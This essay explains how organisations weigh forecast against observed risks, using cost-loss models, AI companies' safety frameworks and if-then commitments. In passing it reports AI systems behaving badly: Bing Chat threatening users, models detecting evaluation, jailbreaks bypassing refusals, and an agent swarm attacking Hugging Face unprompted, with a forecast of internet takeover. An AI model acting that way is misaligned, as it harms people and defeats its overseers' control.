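# How organisations decide whether to act on forecast or observed risks

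## Forecast risks, observed risks and reasons to act now

Organisations change how they handle a danger either because it has already caused harm or because someone predicts that it will. A chemical company responds to harm when it fits a second shut-off valve to its tanks after one of them has leaked. Anthropic, an American AI company, responded to a prediction in May 2025 when it added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4. Its policy, as of that February, called for those safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recount in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that the company acted because it could not rule out that the model needed the safeguards.

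An *observed risk* is a danger shown by harm that has already happened, or by a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A *forecast risk* is a danger inferred from trends, tests, models or argument before any such harm has happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, draws a similar line for AI. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incidents" for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential dangers. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses.

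A *present reason* is a cost, duty, deadline or benefit that falls on the decision-maker now and favours acting now. It is separate from the evidence about the risk. A leaking tank usually provides both, because a leak brings claims and inspectors, but evidence can exist for decades before there is a strong present reason to act. Tobacco companies, for example, lacked a strong enough reason of their own to change course until long after the harm was on record. Robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, including a 1954 study that showed a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The four largest settled with state attorneys general only in 1998, under an agreement estimated to cost $200 billion to $240 billion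 over its first 25 years.

Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce. Many have published a *safety framework*, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), these frameworks usually describe how the developer will test for dangerous capabilities, which capabilities trigger a heightened response, and what security measures apply at each threshold. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has two capability levels. "High" capabilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" ones bring a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready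 precedent. These frameworks are promises to act on forecast risks, in the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place".

### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence of danger varies in how much inference is needed to link it to harm. Harm that has already occurred needs the least, but the record of it is incomplete. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, holds over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats such counts as a hard lower bound. The true harm may be much larger, and on some questions the evidence does not support even an order-of-magnitude estimate.

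A near miss comes next, because someone must judge what would have happened if things had gone slightly differently. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm meant to count the machines on the internet. It compromised 5–10% of them within a day, and he could not stop it. The worm did harm, but it was also a near miss of something worse, since better code could have let it run undetected for months. Researchers had pointed out the underlying weaknesses well before. Bommasani and colleagues write that policymakers nonetheless kept responding to individual incidents and left the structure of the network's security unchanged.

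The next kind of evidence is a dangerous capability measured in a test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind picks tasks that represent a form of misuse, runs the model on them, and compares the score with a level chosen in advance to mark where misuse becomes possible. In tests from early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. The tasks are only a proxy for a real attack. Models can also often detect that they are being evaluated, so a test may understate what they would do in use.

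Extrapolating a trend requires one more assumption, that the trend will continue. OpenAI made this assumption in April 2025, when it reported that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It expected rapid improvement to give them this ability in the near future.

A theoretical argument ranks last because it includes no measurement of the danger itself. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation because they could not risk a test. The example, which Shah and colleagues use, also shows that the ranking is a rule of thumb, since a calculation based on well-understood physics can deserve more trust than a near miss that nobody understands. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do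 extensive harm without watching one explode. Arguments about AI have no comparable science to support them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) cites the lack of any agreed standard in machine learning for quantifying catastrophic risk.

### When acting now beats waiting

Acting early may waste money or do damage, but waiting may mean acting too late. Shah and colleagues, among others, call this the evidence dilemma. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the choice more precisely.

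Let C be the cost of a precaution, p the probability that the danger is real, and L the loss if it is real and nobody acts. A precaution taken in time prevents a fraction r of that loss. A *timely warning* is evidence that arrives while there is still time to prevent most of the harm. If the danger is real, such a warning comes with probability q. The organisation can take the precaution now, or wait and take it only if a timely warning comes.

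Compare each course with doing nothing at all. Acting now costs C for certain and prevents a loss of rL with probability p, so the expected gain is prL − C. Waiting brings a gain only if the danger is real and the warning comes, which has probability pq. The organisation then pays C and prevents rL, so the expected gain from waiting is pq(rL − C). Acting now is better when

prL − C > pq(rL − C),

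which rearranges to

**C(1 − pq) < p(1 − q)rL.**

The left side is the expected saving from waiting, which is the cost of the precaution reduced by the chance of having to pay it later anyway. The right side is the expected loss from waiting, which is the preventable part of the loss multiplied by the chance that the danger is real and comes without warning.

Suppose C = 10 and L = 1,000, in millions of dollars, with p = 5% and r = 80%. If no warning is expected, the precaution saves 40 on average and costs 10, so the organisation should act. If the chance of a warning, q, is 50%, acting now is still better, with a net gain of 30 against 19.75 for waiting. The two options are equal when q is about 76%, and waiting is better above that.

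Weather forecasters have long used the simplest case of the rule, C < pL, which assumes that no warning will come and that the precaution removes the whole loss. *Predictability and economic value* traces this cost-loss model back to Ångström in 1922. Regnier and Harr, in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, replaced the one-time decision whether to protect before a hurricane with a choice between protecting and waiting, repeated every six hours when a new forecast arrives. Their rule is to prepare if C is less than pL minus the value of waiting, which is pq(rL − C) in the notation used here.

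The 76% figure is based on the assumptions that a precaution costs the same later as now and that there are no false warnings. Neither holds for hurricanes. The table shows the effect of relaxing each assumption and of changing p.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better once q exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| The precaution is free if taken later | 75% |
| It costs five times as much later | 80% |
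| It costs twenty times as much later | never |
| A 20% chance of a false warning when there is no danger | 81% |
| p is 10% | 89% |
| p is 2% | 38% |

A later fall in the price of precautions hardly matters, because an organisation that waits pays that price at most one time in twenty, but a steep rise matters a good deal. Regnier and Harr include such a rise in their model, where preparing for a storm costs more as it gets closer. For AI, it is unclear whether the price will rise or fall. Shah and colleagues expect safeguards to be much easier to design once people know how a capability will arise, which favours waiting. The internet's history suggests a reason to act early, because its designers left security gaps in a network meant for a small, trusted community, and those gaps were locked in by the time it had become a commercial system.

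*Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* calculates that if officials accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, over three-quarters of their evacuations will be false alarms. Someone who waits for warnings of this quality before acting will often pay for precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

### How good the forecast is, and whether a warning will come

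People who accept the rule can still disagree about almost every number in it, and estimates of p vary widely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that experts' AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude. Bommasani and colleagues found that some experts think large-scale risks such as AI-enabled biological attack are decades away, while others think societal-scale harm could come within months.

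However, an organisation does not need an exact p. If it expects no warning, the precaution in the example is worth taking whenever p is above 1.25%. Advisers who estimate p at 3% and 30% should therefore both recommend it, while advisers who estimate 0.5% and 5% should give different recommendations. Disagreement about p matters only when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and a company can find the threshold only if it writes its estimates down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that companies should state the probability and size of the harm for each risk they model.

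Disagreement about q is partly about how anyone learns that a technology is dangerous. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), people learn only as time passes. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming, however few sectors have adopted the technology. Going slowly therefore gives people time to learn, and it limits the number of sectors that cannot switch back if the technology proves dangerous. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed that one assumption. In his model a warning can come only from use, and wider use makes a warning more likely, so people learn nothing by holding back. If adoption is reversible, it can be right to adopt in full even when the expected result in the first period is a loss, because the knowledge gained can outweigh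 that loss.

Gans also shows that there is still a case for precaution when adoption is hard to reverse. The harms he mainly has in mind, such as misinformation and lost jobs, have precedents. His argument applies poorly to a disaster that gives no warning before the loss occurs. For that reason, Shah and colleagues reject an "observe and mitigate" approach where harm could be severe enough to damage humanity as a whole.

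Yet Shah and colleagues also defer risks that would need capabilities not expected soon. They assume that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly without a jump in computing power or research effort, so researchers will notice each danger before it arrives. That amounts to a high q. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* takes the opposite view, that capabilities can emerge abruptly. Shah and colleagues do accept that automated AI research could leave very little calendar time to react, even if progress is smooth relative to computing power and research effort.

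### Who bears the loss

So far the organisation has carried the whole loss itself. Suppose that it bears only a share s, and that the rest falls on other people, while it still pays the full cost of the precaution. Its own calculation then has sL in place of L:

C(1 − pq) < p(1 − q)rsL.

With a share of s = 10% and no warning expected, the precaution saves the organisation 4 and costs it 10, so it does not act, although the precaution would save 40 for everyone taken together. Acting is worthwhile for the organisation only if its share is above 25%, and this threshold rises to almost half if there is an even chance of a warning. A small share and the hope of a warning therefore both discourage it from acting. No one has misjudged the danger, and a better forecast of p = 5% would not change the decision.

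An organisation's share of a loss, s, can be small simply because it lacks the money to pay more. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a party treats any liability above its assets as if it equalled its assets. His example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that may build a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. The utility would bear 10% of a $1 billion loss, as in the calculation above, and a smaller share of a larger one. In his model, an injurer liable for all the harm it causes takes no care if its assets are low enough.

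Wealth does not solve the problem when a company never has to pay for the harm it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms that bear only part of the social damage can adopt a risky technology faster than is good for society. Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

If a rival will go ahead regardless, one company's restraint may prevent little of the harm, which means a low r in the rule. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at almost all cognitive tasks, in which a disaster causes equal losses to the leader and the follower. Those losses therefore don't affect a company's choice between leading and following, and even a frightening accident does little to slow the race unless it changes how the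 losses are divided, for instance by prompting governments to impose liability. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that the losses are equal and that the winner takes nearly everything. A company whose own model caused the accident might well face lawsuits and lose customers while its rivals did not, and the accident would then give it a present reason to act as well as evidence of future risk.

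## Waiting for evidence versus acting on forecasts

The debate over whether to act on forecast AI risks is mostly about governments, because a law binds every company at once. A single company deciding whether to delay a model faces the same problem on a smaller scale, though some of the arguments for waiting are weaker when the company restricts only itself.

The International AI Safety Report (2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets out the evidence dilemma. It warns, in a passage that Bommasani and colleagues quote, that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities advance suddenly. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that acting early and waiting can both be mistakes, but people disagree about which mistake is more likely and which would do more harm.

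### Learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general case for tolerating risk in *Trial Without Error* (1979). He wrote it as a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All", and he thought this still held after the accident because mistakes and accidents are a normal part of life.

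Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) develops this into a choice between two strategies. Anticipation means trying to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience means keeping enough spare capacity to cope with dangers once they appear, and learning from each one. Banning a drug is anticipation, while keeping an industry that can develop new drugs for new diseases is resilience. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better, because spare capacity helps against dangers that nobody foresaw, whereas a specific precaution helps only if someone guessed right. Anticipation also allows fewer trials, which leaves fewer mistakes to learn from, and suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to people with less experience of handling it.

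Some mistakes would leave nobody able to learn from them. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, so his position is closer to that of Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind than it may seem. For most risks, they recommend something very like the resilience he favoured. A company should release a technology in stages, watch for harm through monitoring and incident reports, and then aim stricter safeguards at the harm it finds. They point out that premature rules can backfire, and that airline deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. They make an exception for harm to humanity as a whole, which clearly includes human extinction but not a self-driving car crash. They leave society to decide where to draw the line between those two.

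Trial and error can also mislead people while it seems to be working. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. A defender of Wildavsky could answer that the errors were visible, since earlier shuttle flights had come back with damaged seals of the kind that later failed, and that NASA failed to learn from them. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it also means that a real organisation may not learn from its errors in time.

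### Whether the forecasts can bear the weight

Wildavsky doubted that people can predict which danger will strike. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) focus on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify such an estimate to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail.

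Induction cannot establish the probability of extinction from AI, because no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Deduction needs a reliable model of how the event would come about. Astronomers have one for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. The unknowns about AI concern technological progress and governance, which nobody can model in that way. This leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with training and a strong record in forecasting, put it at 0.38%.

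Narayanan and Kapoor show why choosing between forecasters by their track records doesn't work for rare events. Suppose that forecaster F knows the true probability of every event, and that G knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. G therefore overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Let ε be G's floor, 0.01 here, and let the true probabilities be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only a fraction ε of events fall below the floor. On those events, the two forecasters' scores under the usual logarithmic rule differ by about ε, so their averages over all events differ by about ε². Random variation in an average of N scores shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so detecting F's advantage takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

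The argument gives a convincing reason not to treat 3% as a measurement. It also shows a weakness in the act-now-or-wait rule when the stakes are extreme, because the decision then depends entirely on a probability that nobody can check. The larger the loss, the lower the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile, so if the loss is billions of lives, almost any probability above zero will justify almost any precaution.

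None of this shows that the risk is low. One reader commented under the essay that if the forecasts are this poor, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary, let alone that they would increase the risk, as the essay claims. The essay does not answer this objection directly, but it argues that the burden of proof lies with those who want the state to limit people's freedom, and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader responded that such policies should also be adequate if the risk is high.

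The burden-of-proof argument is about the legitimacy of state power, and it has little force inside a company. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A board doesn't need to convince every reasonable citizen before holding back its own model, just as it doesn't before cancelling a product for commercial reasons.

Forecasts of danger can take forms other than a probability of extinction. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues count prediction as evidence when it is based on historical comparison, modelling and simulation, or adversarial tests in which people try to make a system misbehave. Medicine can prioritise randomised trials because the science behind it is mature, but the science of evaluating AI is not, so they argue that policymakers have to draw on a wider range of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably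 accept much of this. They favour forecasts of milestones such as benchmark results and economic effects, where forecasters can build a meaningful track record.

### How much evidence to demand

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, and said that regulation had to be "based on empirical evidence and science". The same month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) made a careful academic case for that position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard", because a major law passed without a clear understanding of the danger may do more harm than good.

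The article calls for more action than the term "evidence-based" might suggest. Narayanan and his sixteen co-authors expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future. They wanted laboratory tests and real-world monitoring to give early warning, and a blueprint that sets out a response to each possible development, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm. People who disagree about how likely a development is could still agree on what to do if it happens.

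Casper and colleagues object that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent anyone from gathering it. Developers hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to withhold it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Lawyers also commonly warn companies that an engineer's email about a hazard may be shown to a jury, which gives companies another reason for secrecy. If regulators wait for evidence of harm before requiring disclosure, and developers disclose only what is required, regulators may never get that evidence.

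Casper and colleagues propose separating rules about what developers may do ("substantive" regulation) from rules about how they go about it ("process" regulation). In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner. They list fifteen process measures for AI, including registration of the largest models, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one, a government AI safety institute. California has since passed a frontier AI law.

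Casper and colleagues answer two objections to the measures. The first is that they would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments and staged deployment. That doesn't help a small developer that has promised nothing, but most proposals apply only above a threshold of cost or computing power, and a badly set registration threshold would only create some unnecessary paperwork. The second objection is that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation later. They answer that it would do so only if the disclosed information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy ought to work. A company that fears regulation has no good objection to this in principle, though it may reasonably worry that officials will misread what it discloses.

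Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of the motives behind calls for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to AI businesses that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. Bommasani and four of his co-authors later worked on the California report, which recommends public disclosure, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harm. By mid-2025 the two camps therefore largely agreed on process rules, but they still disagreed about how much evidence should precede a burdensome restriction, such as a ban on releasing a model.

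Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks that people who want to stop AI development until risk management is mature and people who want no restrictions until then both ask for too much rigour too early. Risk management could take decades to mature. Nuclear regulators can quantify their risks because they study a limited set of accidents that damage the reactor core. For AI-assisted biological weapons, there are no past incidents or dangerous systems to study, and firm answers may not be available until such systems exist. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to publish rough safety policies now, try them out, and revise them often, as software companies do with their products.

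Critics call such policies vague. Karnofsky replies that the realistic alternative to a rough policy is no policy. This seems right, but his approach works only if companies revise their policies and the revisions improve them. A company that can revise its policy quickly can also weaken it quickly. Karnofsky conceded in December 2024 that there had been few public revisions. He also disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose policies he was defending.

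### Whether a pause in 2023 would have helped

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calling on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The laboratories were to use the time to develop shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit, but they did not pause the training.

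Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now wants the AI industry to slow down, but still thinks it was right not to in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) questions what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can reveal a lot about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

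Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up their successors' development, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei treats it as a near miss. His case for acting combines this observed event with a forecast extrapolated from it. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

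His argument about 2023 concerns whether a pause would have worked, so even someone who thought catastrophe quite likely could have accepted it. The argument is strong for technical research, because a six-month halt would have delayed the informative models along with the dangerous ones.

The case for waiting is much weaker for everything else that takes time. Amodei gives public deliberation as a second reason to slow down now, but people could have deliberated in 2023, and developed the audited safety protocols that the open letter asked for, without more capable models. He also says that parts of his present plan need coordination across the industry and between governments, which will be much harder than what Anthropic can do alone. If that coordination takes years to build, the best time to start was probably before the models became informative. Anthropic also had a commercial reason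 to keep going, because it had released its first Claude model in the same month as the letter.

### DeepMind's rule for deferring risks

Amodei judged one pause after the event. Shah and colleagues offer a general way to decide in advance which dangers deserve work now. Their reasoning amounts to a procedure:

1. Ask whether the harm could be severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. If it could not, release the technology in stages and respond to the harm that appears.
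2. If it could, identify the capabilities that the harm requires, and ask whether improvements already in sight could produce them.
3. If they could, start work on research and safeguards now.
4. If they could not, defer the risk until there is more evidence about those capabilities. The evidence may show that the worry was unfounded, or it may suggest a better safeguard.
5. Keep measuring the capabilities behind each deferred risk, so that it can move onto the current list in time.

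"In sight" covers systems built with roughly today's methods, up to the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues therefore address misuse by criminals, deliberate deception by AI agents, and the danger that an AI system might sabotage the research it helps with now. They defer the novel risks from superintelligence and the risks from systems that edit their own internal parameters.

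Shah and colleagues also defer "goal drift", the possibility that a model could reason so powerfully while in use that it forms new concepts of the world and its goals shift as a result. In 2025 they judged that models were still far too weak at this kind of learning, citing as partial support ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles intended to be easy for people and hard for AI. That support has since weakened, because AI systems' scores on the first version have risen sharply. High puzzle scores don't show that a model's goals will drift, and Shah and colleagues had other grounds, including limits in how current models process long chains of reasoning. But they also said that researchers should keep monitoring this ability, so by their own rule the deferral is due for review.

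Waiting for evidence of a danger is safe only if the evidence appears early enough for someone to respond. The approach described by Shah and colleagues allows for some surprises in what AI models can do, within three limits. A model must not go from incapable to reliable at a task in one step. Surprises must be rare enough that a company can make an urgent effort to deal with each one. Any jump must also be confined to a narrow skill, because the model's other weaknesses will then usually stop it from completing a complex attack.

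Shah and colleagues have fairly good evidence on general capabilities. Researchers have predicted a model's average scores on broad sets of tests from models trained with a tenth of its computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That is accurate enough to rule out a leap from chatbot to superintelligence, but a 20-point error can be the difference between a model that usually fails at a task and one that usually succeeds. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few jumps from chance to above 90%. Two of these, GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip up language models, involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing power. A company can therefore get more warning by scaling up in smaller steps and testing at each one.

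Some apparent jumps in test performance come from the scoring method. If a test gives no credit until the whole answer is right, steady improvement looks like sudden success, and a measure with partial credit would show a smoother rise. Shah and colleagues admit that this offers limited reassurance, because an attacker also needs the whole answer to be right, and researchers may find the smoother measure only after the jump has surprised them.

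They also acknowledge another gap in the assumption. Someone outside the company may discover a new way of prompting a released model or connecting it to tools. Its users would suddenly gain abilities that no safety test had covered, even though neither the model nor the computing power behind it had changed.

The largest difficulty is that automated AI research might leave little calendar time. Shah and colleagues use a standard growth model to examine how fast such research could go. In the model, r is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient software increases research effort, which further improves the software. Growth keeps accelerating if r is above 1. The best-measured estimate is for computer chess, at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15.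 The median estimates for several other fields are above 1, but the differences from 1 are not statistically significant. The model ignores the computing power that experiments need, which would slow growth, and any increase in the number of chips, which would speed it up.

So a company could see every capability arrive in the expected order and still lack the weeks it needs to build a safeguard. Shah and colleagues hope that AI will speed up safety research at about the same rate, at least for the foreseeable future, but say that it is hard to predict beyond that. Amodei dates the acceleration to the summer of 2026, so whether safety research will keep pace has become a practical question sooner than a reader in 2025 might have expected. The evidence for gradual progress is a good reason to think that a company that tests often will notice a new danger, but a much weaker reason to think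 that it will have time to respond.

### The value of keeping options open

A standard idea from economics shows why both those who wait for evidence and those who act on forecasts can claim to be cautious. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area. A developer can build on preserved land later, but nobody can restore the original landscape after it is developed. They showed that if better information will come, a positive expected benefit is not enough to justify making the irreversible choice now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

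Suppose that an irreversible step will either gain 60 or lose 40, with equal probability. Taking it today is worth 10 on average. If the answer will be known next year, the decision-maker can wait and take the step only if it is a good one, which is worth half of 60, or 30, less the cost of a year's delay. Waiting without learning anything would be worth at most 10. The chance to learn before committing is therefore worth 20, and waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than that. If V is the uncertain net benefit of the step, this option value is

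E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0).

The formula applies to whichever step is harder to undo. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies, but it can release withheld weights at any time. OpenAI kept that choice open in 2019 by releasing GPT-2 in stages. Option value favours precaution in such cases. The case for precaution is strongest when the risk is extinction, because nobody would be left to use new information.

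Regulation can also be hard to reverse. Karnofsky points out that every change to a law means another political battle, and that taking powers back from an agency may require one too. Delay can do permanent harm as well. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and slower medical research would lead to more such deaths.

Waiting has no option value if nothing will be learned in the meantime, or if nothing learned could change the decision. This weakens the case for delay in Gans's model, where only use produces a warning. It also suggests that reporting duties, staged releases and pauses with a fixed end deserve support from people on both sides, because they leave room to change course. These precautions are most useful when someone has planned what to find out while they are in place.

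### Where the two views part on the facts

Much of the remaining disagreement is factual, and the most important question is probably whether a warning lasts long enough to build and install a safeguard. The warning period runs from the first test that reveals a dangerous capability to the first serious harm. If this period is usually longer than the time needed for the safeguard, DeepMind can safely defer much of that work. If automated research shortens it to weeks, a company has to prepare the safeguard before the test result comes in.

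People also disagree about whether evidence will accumulate unless the law requires developers to disclose it. Researchers could test this by comparing what developers publish voluntarily with what they disclose after such a law takes effect. A large difference would support Casper and colleagues, because it would mean that regulators had been waiting for information that developers already held.

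Amodei's view of 2023 depends on how well early safety work carries over to later systems. If safeguards and audit methods developed on weak models still work on strong ones, time for early safety work is valuable and the open letter looks better in hindsight. If each generation of models needs new methods, most of the useful work has to wait for those models.

It is also unclear how easily rules and releases can be reversed in practice. Governments repeal laws and companies withdraw models from their own services, but both can be slow, and neither can recall weights that others have already copied.

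Wildavsky's case for resilience depends on whether people learn enough from small accidents to prevent large ones. The attack on Hugging Face is an early test. Amodei says every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. If they do so before a more capable swarm causes serious damage, resilience will have worked roughly as Wildavsky described.

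## Conditional commitments by AI companies

A third view in the debate between acting on forecasts and waiting for evidence is that a company can make a plan before settling which forecast is right. In 2024, Bommasani, Narayanan and their co-authors called for a blueprint based on this idea. By then the leading AI companies had begun to write their own plans for what to do if a model gained a particular dangerous capability.

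A *conditional commitment*, usually called an if-then commitment, is a company's promise to delay a model that gains a certain capability, the *trigger*, until a particular safeguard is in place. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He thought it could appeal both to people who expect the capability soon, because they would expect important safeguards soon, and to people who expect it late or never, because they would expect the company to do little beyond running tests.

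### Karnofsky's example: advice on weapons

Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and even fewer of those people want to use them. A model that gave every user an expert's help would greatly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack.

The trigger in his example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

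No company can directly test whether its model would help novices build a weapon. In the ideal experiment, one group of novices would use the model, another would use only search engines and textbooks, and researchers would count how many in each group built a weapon. Karnofsky describes safer and cheaper substitutes. Novices could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. A human expert could stand in for a future model by advising novices over a chat service. Researchers would learn where advice helps most and could turn the transcripts into automated tests. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, and most tests in 2024 were of roughly this kind.

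The simpler tests set tasks that are easier than building a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is probably not much use as an adviser, but a model that does well may still be far from the trigger. A bad score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get good answers, because a different prompt, further training or better tools can bring out an ability that the first attempt missed. Karnofsky therefore suggests a safety margin: the company acts when tests suggest that a model is fairly near the trigger, without waiting for proof that the model has reached it. With this margin, the company will sometimes impose costly safeguards on a model that does not need them.

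Once the commitment applies, the company may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The first safeguard was an unsolved problem in 2024, because users could find prompts that got round models' refusals for nearly any task, which is known as "jailbreaking".

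If the company cannot provide both safeguards, it should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky expected this would probably mean pausing development once there were warning signs that the trigger was close.

The last part is an escape clause, in which a company can reserve the right to abandon the commitment if a developer that has made no such commitment is close to building more capable models. The clause reduces the risk that careful companies fall behind careless ones, but it also makes the commitment depend on how the least careful serious competitor behaves. Karnofsky saw voluntary commitments as a trial of rules that regulators could later enforce, and did not expect them to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

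He also thought that the approach suits only some risks, and works best where a company can prevent a distinct catastrophe in advance. For damage that builds up over many small incidents, he recommended watching and reacting, because there may be no single capability that could serve as a trigger.

### Why a company would prepare before the trigger

A conditional commitment can give a company a reason to act on a forecast now, because safeguards take time to build. If the company has promised not to use a model until its safeguards are ready, starting late may leave a finished model unused while engineers complete them.

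The size of this incentive depends on five quantities. Let E be the extra cost of starting work on the safeguard now, and a the probability that the capability arrives before a late start would have finished the job. Let d be the resulting delay in months, M the cost of each month, and h the probability that the company would honour its promise and wait. Starting now is worthwhile for the company if

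**E < a × h × d × M.**

Suppose E is $20 million, a is 30%, d is six months and M is $50 million. If the company is certain to keep its promise, a late start has an expected cost of $90 million, so the company should start now.

This condition does not depend on the size of the harm. A company that would bear only a tenth of a disaster's cost may have too little reason to prevent it, but it bears the whole cost of a delay to its own model. This is the main advantage of using a conditional commitment to give a company reason to act now.

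The forecast still matters because, with these numbers, a manager who estimates *a* at less than about 7% has no financial reason to start early, even if the promise is certain to hold. People with different forecasts can therefore sign the same commitment and then disagree about how many staff to hire.

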